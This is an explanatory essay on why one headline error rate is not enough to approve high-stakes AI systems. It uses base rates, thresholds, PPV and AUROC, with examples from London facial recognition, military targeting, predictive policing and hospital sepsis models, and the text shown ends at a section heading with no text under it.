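# Why a single error rate is not enough to authorize high-stakes AI

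## What an error rate counts and what a deployment decision needs to know

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong when checked against the right answers. Accuracy is the share that are right, so a system that is 90% accurate has a 10% error rate. People who build, sell or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) systems often quote one such number for all the cases in a test. This is the headline error rate. It eventually reaches someone, such as a police chief, a hospital board or a military commander, who must make an authorization decision, which means deciding whether to approve the system and on what terms.

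In *How Accurate is Your New Tool or Technology?*, Kattan says "percent accurate" is popular in medicine because everyone understands it, but advises readers never to trust it. One problem is that people understand it in different ways. If officials hear that a system is wrong 10% of the time, one will assume that one alarm in ten is false and another that the system misses one real case in ten, but neither conclusion follows from that figure.

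### Where the decision comes up

Police forces use AI both to forecast crime and to identify suspects. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign page from the British civil liberties group Liberty, describes tools that estimate where and when crimes will happen, who will commit them and even who the victims might be. Live facial recognition cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists this use first.

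Hospitals use AI in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. For example, a model can estimate how likely a patient is to need critical care from the information available on arrival. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which nurses with such a tool identified critical patients more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

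Armed forces use AI to nominate people, vehicles or buildings as targets for attack. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

The best-known authorization decision involving a single error rate is also military. Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’*, reported that early in the war in Gaza the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the kill lists of a system called Lavender, although it knew the system made "errors" in about 10 percent of cases. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the Israeli military disputes this and calls Lavender "simply a database". RUSI's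 *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

Even if the 10 percent figure is right, it is unclear which cases it covers. If it covers only the people Lavender marked, then about one in ten of them was marked by mistake, and the figure leaves out every militant the system missed. If it covers everyone the system assessed, then it combines wrongly marked people with missed militants, and the share of mistakes among those marked could be much higher than one in ten. Distinguishing between these readings requires counting each outcome separately.

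### The four outcomes

Many of these systems come down to a yes-or-no judgement. The face matches or it does not; the patient needs critical care or can wait. Call a case a true case if it really is what the system looks for, and a non-case if it is not. The judgement can then end in four ways:

- a true alarm (or true positive), when the system flags a true case;
- a false alarm (false positive), when it flags a non-case;
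- a true all-clear (true negative), when it leaves a non-case unflagged;
- a false all-clear (false negative), or simply a miss, when it leaves a true case unflagged.

Three rates describe how often these outcomes occur. Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged; one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. IEEE's *Sensitivity and specificity* traces this pair to signal detection theory and epidemiology. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are true cases, and it belongs to the population rather than to the software: the same camera will meet a different base rate at a football ground and at a school gate. (None of the three is the share of alarms that are right, the positive predictive value, which depends on all of them.)

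With these rates the headline error rate takes the following form:

error rate = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of all cases that are misses, and the second is the share that are false alarms. The headline error rate is their sum, so it does not show how many of the errors are of each kind.

Suppose a hospital tests two triage systems on the same 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are critically ill, a base rate of 1%.

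| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 100 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 200 | 100 |
| True all-clears | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Headline error rate | 2% | 2% |

The formula gives 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.0202 for System A and 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0101 for System B. Both come to 0.02. System A finds every critically ill patient but also prompts 200 unnecessary urgent assessments. System B sends all 100 critically ill patients to the waiting room, and every alarm it raises is false. A board that knows only the 2% error rate cannot tell which system it is about to buy.

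Replacing the error rate with another single number would not fully solve this problem. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) explain why in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense. Any test has a fixed number of cases and a fixed number of true cases among them. Subtracting the misses from the true cases gives the true alarms, and subtracting the false alarms from the remaining cases gives the true all-clears. Misses and false alarms can vary independently, so a full description of the system needs both.

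If one system has higher sensitivity and another has higher specificity, which is better depends on whether misses or false alarms do more damage. Anyone who ranks them by accuracy is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing, because accuracy gives them the same weight.

### The threshold

Most such systems give each case a score and flag every case that scores above a set value, the threshold. Ish and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that gives a crude phishing email a score of 0.99 and a sophisticated one 0.55. The filter flags both if the threshold is 0.5, but lets the sophisticated email through to the inbox if it is 0.6. The researchers call the threshold a "knob" and compare its two extremes to a perimeter alarm that goes off at every passing bird and one that stays silent during a break-in.

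Invented figures for one triage model, again with 10,000 patients of whom 100 are critically ill, show what turning the knob does.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Headline error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 90 | 60% | 99.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 300 | 80% | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,200 | 95% | 87.9% | 12.1% |

The software is the same in every row. As the threshold drops, misses fall from 40 to 5 and false alarms rise from 90 to 1,200. The error rate is lowest at 0.9, where the model misses 40 of the 100 critically ill patients, so a vendor who wanted to advertise a low figure would choose that setting. A course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, has the heading "The threshold is a choice", and someone has to make it. An error rate describes a system at only one threshold. If a hospital approves the model at 0.9 and its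 staff later change the setting to 0.5, the figure in the approval file no longer applies.

Something like this trade appears in research on triage. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled how AI assistance might affect 10,000 emergency department visits. Using assumed base rates and thresholds rather than hospital counts, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Across both ranges, the extra false alarms outnumber the misses avoided, so total errors rise by 7 to 108 per 10,000 visits. The AI tool would therefore have a worse headline error rate, though a clinician might well accept the exchange.

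Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which avoids the problem of choosing one arbitrarily, but a hospital has to run the system at some threshold. Ashour and El-Banna found a high pooled AUROC of 0.874 in four studies of adult emergency patients, but concluded that such values do not establish that AI triage is superior at the thresholds that matter in a clinic.

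### What the decision needs and the figure omits

An official deciding whether to approve an AI system needs information that a single overall error rate doesn't provide: how many people the system will wrongly flag or miss, who those people are, what will happen to them, whether the errors will happen together, and whether the error rate will stay the same once the system is in use.

The number of people affected by errors depends on volume as well as on the error rate. At 1,000 nominated targets a day, each percentage point of wrong nominations would mean ten wrong targets a day. Volume also matters to the people who must deal with the alarms. Ish and colleagues show, with an artificial example, that a less accurate system can be more useful to intelligence analysts, and that the better choice may change with how much output they have time to review.

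Counts from real deployments tend to cover only some of the four outcomes. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the trial with 173 arrests. The arrest count is evidence of benefit, but it does not show how many people officers stopped by mistake or how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

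A trial by London's rail police had the opposite gap. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces, and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. That is an excellent false-alarm rate, but a system that never flagged anyone would have no false matches at all, so the rate doesn't show whether the system helps police find the people they are looking for.

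An error rate averaged over all cases can hide a much higher rate for one group. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, has raised the possibility of racial bias in the London cameras and, as SC Media notes, points to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. An overall error rate cannot rule out a pattern of such errors, though one case does not establish it.

An alarm can have very different consequences, from a roadside stop to a military strike. 404 Media, quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project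 Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and caused a third to lose his right arm. Shabibi reports that all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

If a test of AI targeting software checks only whether a vehicle is present, the software is scored as correct when it detects one. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. An error rate for finding objects covers only part of this process, so a commander can be badly wrong about who is in a vehicle that the software detected correctly.

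An error rate also doesn't show when the errors happen. A 2% error rate could describe a system that gets two cases in every hundred wrong each day, or one that works perfectly for 49 days and fails on every case on the fiftieth. A hospital may be able to handle a small, steady number of mistakes but not have enough staff for a day when every output is wrong. Officials also cannot assume that a human check will catch the failures. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

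Finally, a test result describes performance only on the cases tested. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. On 10,000 real cases, the best agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%. The gap does not measure a loss of quality, because a model can disagree with the algorithm and still be right, but a buyer who had seen only the first figure could not have predicted the second.

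Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models change constantly, so testing them once and deploying them indefinitely no longer makes sense. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, which leaves at most a month to find out how a model's test results relate to its behaviour in the field.

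## Base rates: how often an alarm is right when the target is rare

An officer who receives a facial recognition alert, or a nurse whose screen marks a patient as critical, needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right. That probability, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends partly on the base rate, so the same software's alarms can be nearly always right in one place and nearly always wrong in another.

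### Deriving the PPV

An alarm can come about in two ways. The system may flag a true case, which happens in a share of all cases equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. Or it may flag a non-case, which happens in a share equal to (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

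This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. The rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is seen by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the case is a true one, the evidence is the alarm, and the starting probability is the base rate.

Take a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and give it 100,000 cases at each of three base rates.

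| Base rate | True cases | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Headline error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.0% |

In every row, the system finds nine in ten true cases and wrongly flags one in a hundred non-cases. From the second row to the third, true alarms drop from 900 to 90, but false alarms hardly change because nearly everyone is a non-case in both. The overall error rate falls as the target gets rarer, so an official who compared the three settings by error rate would conclude that the system works best in the third, where 92% of its alarms are false.

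Odds make the calculation quicker. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is true by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999 before the alarm and 90 to 999 after it, or roughly 1 to 11. The alarm is strong evidence because it makes a true case about 80 times more probable, but the probability is still low because it started so low. Many real targets are rare, such as people in a crowd who are on a police watchlist, or patients on a ward who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

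Specificity usually matters more than sensitivity in making alarms trustworthy. Downey's *Fairness and Fallacy* illustrates this with Covid tests among people with mild symptoms, assuming that 10% of them are infected. With specificity at 98%, raising the sensitivity from 87% to 95% increases the PPV, the share of positive results that are correct, only from 83% to 84%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% as well increases the PPV to 99%. But if only one in 1,000 people with the same symptoms had Covid, a positive result from even this better test would be right only about 49% of the time.

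### Base-rate neglect

People often ignore the base rate, and expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. Downey describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers asked 61 doctors how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%. Only 14 of the doctors got it right, and the most common answer, given by 27, was 95%.

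The question omits the test's sensitivity, but this makes almost no difference, because even a test that caught every case would produce about 50 false positives for each true one. The doctors were a convenience sample, so the experiment can't establish how many doctors in general make the mistake. It does suggest how they make it, because subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% gives 95%.

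That subtraction is wrong because 5% is the share of healthy people who test positive, not the share of positive results that are false. Both shares start from the number of healthy people who test positive, but the first divides it by all healthy people and the second by all positive results. In the bottom row of the table above, the 999 false alarms are 1% of the 99,900 non-cases and 92% of the 1,089 alarms.

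The reported 10% error figure for Lavender could involve the same confusion. Suppose it means the system marked one in ten of the civilians it assessed. Suppose also, for illustration, that 2% of the people assessed were militants and that the system found 90% of them. Out of every 10,000 people assessed, it would then mark 180 militants and 980 civilians, so about 84% of the people on the list would be civilians.

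Neglecting the base rate can also make a poor method look good. Some American police officers train as "Drug Recognition Experts" to judge whether drivers are on drugs. One frequently cited study reported on 173 blood samples from drivers these officers had judged to be on drugs, and 94% contained a drug other than alcohol. However, other officers had already arrested the drivers on suspicion of impairment, and Downey estimates that at least 86% of the suspects in the study had taken drugs. At that rate, if experts wrongly accused 40% of drug-free drivers, 94% of their accusations would still be correct. If half the drivers were on drugs, which Downey suggests as a possible figure for people stopped for driving erratically, 71% of the same experts' accusations would be correct. At a random checkpoint where 2% of drivers were on drugs, about 5% would be correct.

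So an official can't assume that a PPV or a headline error rate from one setting will hold in another. Someone has to recalculate the PPV for the place where the system will be used.

### Crime predictions in Plainfield

A particular type of crime in a particular place during a particular shift is a very rare target. Geolitica, an American company called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments software that tried to predict such crimes from past crime reports. In 2023, when the company was about to close, The Markup, a US newsroom that investigates technology, published a critical study titled *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*.

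Its reporters obtained 23,760 predictions that Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. They set aside 129 because police had visited those locations, which might have deterred a crime, and kept 23,631. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that location during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. For robbery or aggravated assault the rate was 0.6%, and for burglary it was 0.1%.

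This success rate is a PPV, and it matters to a police department with a limited number of patrol cars, because officers who followed the predictions would have found a matching crime at fewer than one location in 200. (In Plainfield they didn't follow them. Officials said they never used the software to direct patrols and eventually dropped it.)

But a low PPV does not by itself show that the software was terrible at predicting crimes, as the headline claimed. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a town where the most crimes of any type reported in one day was 22. If each crime could match only one prediction, even perfect foresight would have given a success rate of at most 28% on that day, and much less on an ordinary one. Some correct predictions will also have been counted as wrong, because victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police. If unreported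 crimes fell in the predicted places as often as reported ones, the true success rate might be around double the published one, which would still be low.

A fair test of the software would compare its success rate with the rate someone could achieve without it. In a hypothetical town with 600 locations the size of Geolitica's and one burglary every two days, a prediction that picked a location and a shift at random would come true about 0.04% of the time. A success rate of 0.1% would then be two and a half times the rate expected by chance. If the same town had about 1.3 burglaries a day, random guessing would also score 0.1%, and the software would have added nothing. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts are useful.

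Beating chance would be a weak test, since crime clusters and police know roughly where. A simple map of past crimes is a better baseline. In a 2019 master's thesis cited by The Markup, Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers believed their own experience led them to predictions similar to the software's. When her department complained, Geolitica warned that the product "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". This is a base-rate problem, and the warning would have been useful to any small town considering a subscription.

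The Markup published its data and code along with the article. Its analysis calculates a success rate but doesn't compare it with chance or with a map of past crime. The data appear to be good enough for both comparisons, since they include the predictions for each shift, the crime reports and a map of Plainfield's census areas. A researcher could move the predictions to random places in the town and count the successes again. They could also rank places by the crimes reported there in the first few months, use that ranking to predict the remaining months, and see whether Geolitica did better. Both tests require the place and time of each crime, which the reporters needed for their own matching. Without such a test, nobody can tell from the Plainfield figures whether the software was better or worse than a map of past crime. Neither test would solve the separate problem that patrols help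 determine which crimes get into the records.

### Live facial recognition in London

Almost no one who passes a live facial recognition camera is on the police watchlist. The Metropolitan Police began testing the technology in London in 2016, and for years its supporters and critics drew opposite conclusions from the same counts.

The best-documented dispute concerns six test deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) followed what happened after each alert in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, a University of Essex review. The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the remaining 22. Eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

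Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* based its headline on eight correct matches out of 42. It also reports that the Met preferred to divide errors by all the faces the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Both denominators are legitimate. The Met's figure is close to a false-positive rate, so it describes the risk to a passer-by who isn't on the watchlist. Before stopping someone, an officer needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is one minus the PPV.

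The critics' "four out of five" counts all 20 unverified alerts as errors, but Fussey and Murray caution that eight is only the number of matches that police verified as correct. If all four people lost in the crowd were correct matches, the system was right in 12 cases out of 42, or 29%. If every alert the officers dismissed was also correct, it was right in 28 cases, or 67%. The second possibility is far-fetched, although the officers' judgement was not good, since 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. A PPV between 19% and 29% seems most likely, which would still mean that most alerts were false.

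The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) extended the per-alert calculation to every deployment from 2016 to May 2023 and found that about 85% of matches were false. That figure is accurate but combines very different periods. Of the 150 false matches, 95 came from a single event, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, before the Met switched to a reportedly more accurate algorithm. From January 2022 onwards, the group's own table lists 16 true matches and three false ones. Big Brother Watch questions some of the matches that police recorded as true, because it saw people trigger an alert without officers stopping them to check. Even so, an average going back to 2016 was a poor guide to how the system performed in 2023.

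The Met's most recent annual figures continue this trend. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests from September 2024 to September 2025. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In November 2026 this was still the only annual report the Met listed on its facial recognition page. A later, undated statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (Metropolitan Police), similarly reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year".

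Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, or 0.5%, so by the critics' preferred measure, about 99.5% of the system's alerts were correct. SE Londoner reports that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which it calculates as a 99.36% decrease. That figure is more precise than the data justify, because the 87.5% comes from only eight alerts at Oxford Circus in February 2020, seven of which were false. Still, the improvement is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

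It matters what "right" means here. An alert is right if the person is on the watchlist, and a person can be on the watchlist without being wanted for arrest. Registered sex offenders, for example, may be there so that officers can check whether they are obeying court-imposed conditions. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) quotes Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, who said the majority of people flagged were not wanted for arrest. With 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, an alert led to an arrest about 46% of the time. An official who approves the cameras to catch fugitives should look at a different number from one who approves them to recognise faces. (The BBC also reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, which raises the question of how errors differ between groups.)

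The British Transport Police's trial at London stations had a similar false-alert rate but had produced no correct alerts by June 2026. It had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
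|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Rail stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The second and third rows are equally good per face scanned. If the rail cameras had produced correct alerts at the Met's rate, there would have been about 230 by June, but there were none. One alert is far too few to estimate a PPV. The gap of 230 is harder to dismiss, but the counts alone don't show what caused it. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were on, or the cameras missed the people who did.

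### How low the false-positive rate must be

The Met's figures show that alarms for a rare target can be mostly right, provided that the false-positive rate is low enough. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a chosen PPV:

highest false-positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

For a system with a sensitivity of 90%, the limits are approximately as follows.

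| Base rate | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% | For a PPV of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 10,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,110 | 1 in 9,990 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 11,100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Each time the target becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same share of alarms correct. As a rule of thumb, false alarms outnumber true ones once the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate times the sensitivity. The system at the start of this section, with its false-positive rate of 1 in 100, has a PPV just under 50% at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises about 11 false alarms for every true one.

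The true base rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the Met's cameras. But the rate of correct alerts, about one face in 1,450, is enough to work out how rare false alerts had to be. For half the alerts to be right, false alerts could be no more common than correct ones. For 99% to be right, false alerts had to be 99 times rarer, or about one face in 144,000. The Met's rate of false alerts was roughly one face in 300,000.

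If the system had instead made false alerts at the rate seen at Oxford Circus in 2020, the same three million faces would have produced about 2,400 of them, and fewer than half of all alerts would have been right. At 1 in 6,000, a rate that Big Brother Watch says the Met used to quote, there would have been 500 false alerts, and about 80% of all alerts would have been right. The cameras would correctly ignore about 99.92% of ordinary passers-by at the Oxford Circus rate and 99.98% at 1 in 6,000, compared with 99.9997% at the system's actual rate. Most officials would probably regard all three figures as close to perfect, but an alert is more likely to be wrong than right at the first and almost certainly right at the last.

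Better software probably accounts for some of the improvement, and the choice of threshold can also make a large difference. Jacques reports that the Met sets its match threshold at 0.6 or above, and typically at 0.64. A higher threshold causes more misses, which are not included in the PPV. The Met could have achieved its 99.5% even if its cameras had failed to recognise half of the people on the watchlist who passed them.

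Police also have some control over the base rate, because they choose who goes on the watchlist and where to park the van. Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between the length of the watchlist and the number of matches, although some planners argued during the 2018–19 trials that a longer list would produce more. A list of 489 people at Stratford and one of 2,226 in Soho each led to five alerts. A longer list may include more of the people in the crowd, but it also gives every other passer-by more faces to be mistaken for. Location may matter more. At the Met's false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 90%, half of all alerts would be wrong in a place where only one passer-by in 270,000 was on the list.

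## How class imbalance inflates overall scores

Alarms for a rare target are often wrong, but the overall error rate tends to look good because of class imbalance, where one outcome is far more common than the other in the data. When very few people in the data are targets, a system can get most of its correct answers by not flagging people nobody was worried about.

### The system that never raises an alarm

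A triage system that never flags anyone has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Its error rate is therefore base rate × 1 + (1 − base rate) × 0, which equals the base rate. If 1% of patients are critically ill, this system is 99% accurate.

Many useful systems are less accurate than a silent one, which never raises an alarm. Each true alarm removes one of the silent system's errors, and each false alarm adds a new one. A system is therefore more accurate than the silent one only if it raises more true alarms than false ones, meaning its PPV is above 50%. The invented triage model in the first section fails this test at all three of its thresholds. At the lowest threshold, it finds 95 of the 100 critically ill patients, but its accuracy is 11 percentage points lower than that of a system that finds none.

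Even a system that passes the test may do so narrowly. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. A team from the University of York achieved 97.25% accuracy on images it had held back from training. The published rates fit a set of 619 images, 32 of which showed cancerous changes. On those counts, the model found 21 of the 32 and raised six false alarms. A model that never raised an alarm would have found none of them, yet its accuracy would have been 94.8%, only 2.4 percentage points lower.

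The contest ranked teams by their PPV at a sensitivity of 90%, which the organisers considered more relevant to patients. Reaching that sensitivity required a much lower threshold, which cut the York model's PPV on the held-back images from 78% to 8.9%. By the same reconstruction, the model found 29 of the 32 lesions at that threshold but raised about 297 false alarms, and its accuracy dropped to roughly 52%.

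### One sepsis model at four health systems

Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, also sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic released version 2 in 2022, after outside researchers found that version 1 performed poorly. The company says that by August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far. It covered 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system first tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers then collected the scores it gave each patient in daily use, from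 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and organ dysfunction at around the same time. An infection counted as suspected if staff cultured a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, starting close to the time of the culture. Organ dysfunction meant a rise of at least two points on a standard scale of organ failure. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters, or 3.3%. The model had to raise its alarm before the patient met the criteria.

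To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
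| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Error rate | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Error rate if it never alerted | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

At every site, switching off the alerts would have lowered the error rate. In Michigan it would have fallen from about 18% to 4%. Out of every 10,000 encounters there, about 410 involved sepsis. The model caught 246 of them, missed 164 and raised about 1,630 false alarms. With the alerts off, there would have been 410 errors instead of about 1,790, but every case of sepsis would have been missed.

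The comparison is not a reason for Michigan to switch the model off, because accuracy gives an unnecessary check the same weight as a missed case of sepsis, and few doctors would. It also doesn't show that the model helps patients, and the study was not designed to measure whether it saves lives. The alerts did leave some time to act. In the cases the model caught, the typical time between the alert and the patient meeting the criteria for sepsis ranged from 1.9 hours (at Emory) to 10.3 hours (at OHSU).

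The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added little.

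The thresholds range from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Hospitals that buy the same software therefore can't assume they can use the same threshold.

Overall scores can mislead when sepsis is more common at one hospital than another. MetroHealth has a lower error rate than OHSU (5% against 14%) and a higher AUROC (0.92 against 0.85), but a patient flagged at MetroHealth is less likely to have sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and by only 5 at OHSU, because MetroHealth's false-positive rate is a third as high. However, the odds before any alert are nearly four times as high at OHSU (about 1 to 15, against 1 to 55), which more than offsets MetroHealth's threefold advantage. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as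 at OHSU, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right.

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. The researchers ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The difference matters when reading summaries of older research, such as TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, which reports a meta-analysis that gave Epic's sepsis model an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and pointed to the four-system study. The objection is fair, but the four-system study also found low PPVs and a heavy burden of alerts.

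### Why AUROC does not change with the base rate

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A model that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. MetroHealth's 0.92 means that a randomly chosen encounter with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 92 times in 100.

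The base rate doesn't affect the curve because each axis is calculated from only one group, either true cases or non-cases. If a hospital sees ten times as many patients without sepsis and they resemble the earlier ones, the model will raise ten times as many false alarms, so the false alarm rate among those patients stays the same.

*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) confirmed by simulation that class imbalance by itself does not inflate AUROC, although people often say it does. Three classifiers of different quality were each tested on 10,000 cases, of which half, a tenth or a hundredth were positive, and each classifier's AUROC stayed the same. A high AUROC can still mislead by looking impressive. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists a sepsis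 warning system called TREWS with an AUROC of 0.88 in prospective use but a PPV of about 27%.

AUROC does change if the extra non-cases are easier to tell apart from the true cases. When Richardson and colleagues added only non-cases with very low scores, AUROC rose, even though the model had not improved. Something similar may explain part of MetroHealth's 0.92. Half of its patients without sepsis left within about five hours, compared with about a day at OHSU, so many were probably emergency visitors with minor problems. The score may also be high because, as Wong and colleagues suggest, the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient reaches hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 44% at OHSU.

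A study of the same model at other hospitals supports the idea that easy non-cases raise the overall score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases. About 68% of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, so much of the 0.89 comes from ranking seriously ill people above people who were well enough to leave. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with its admitted patients.

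### The dispute over precision-recall curves

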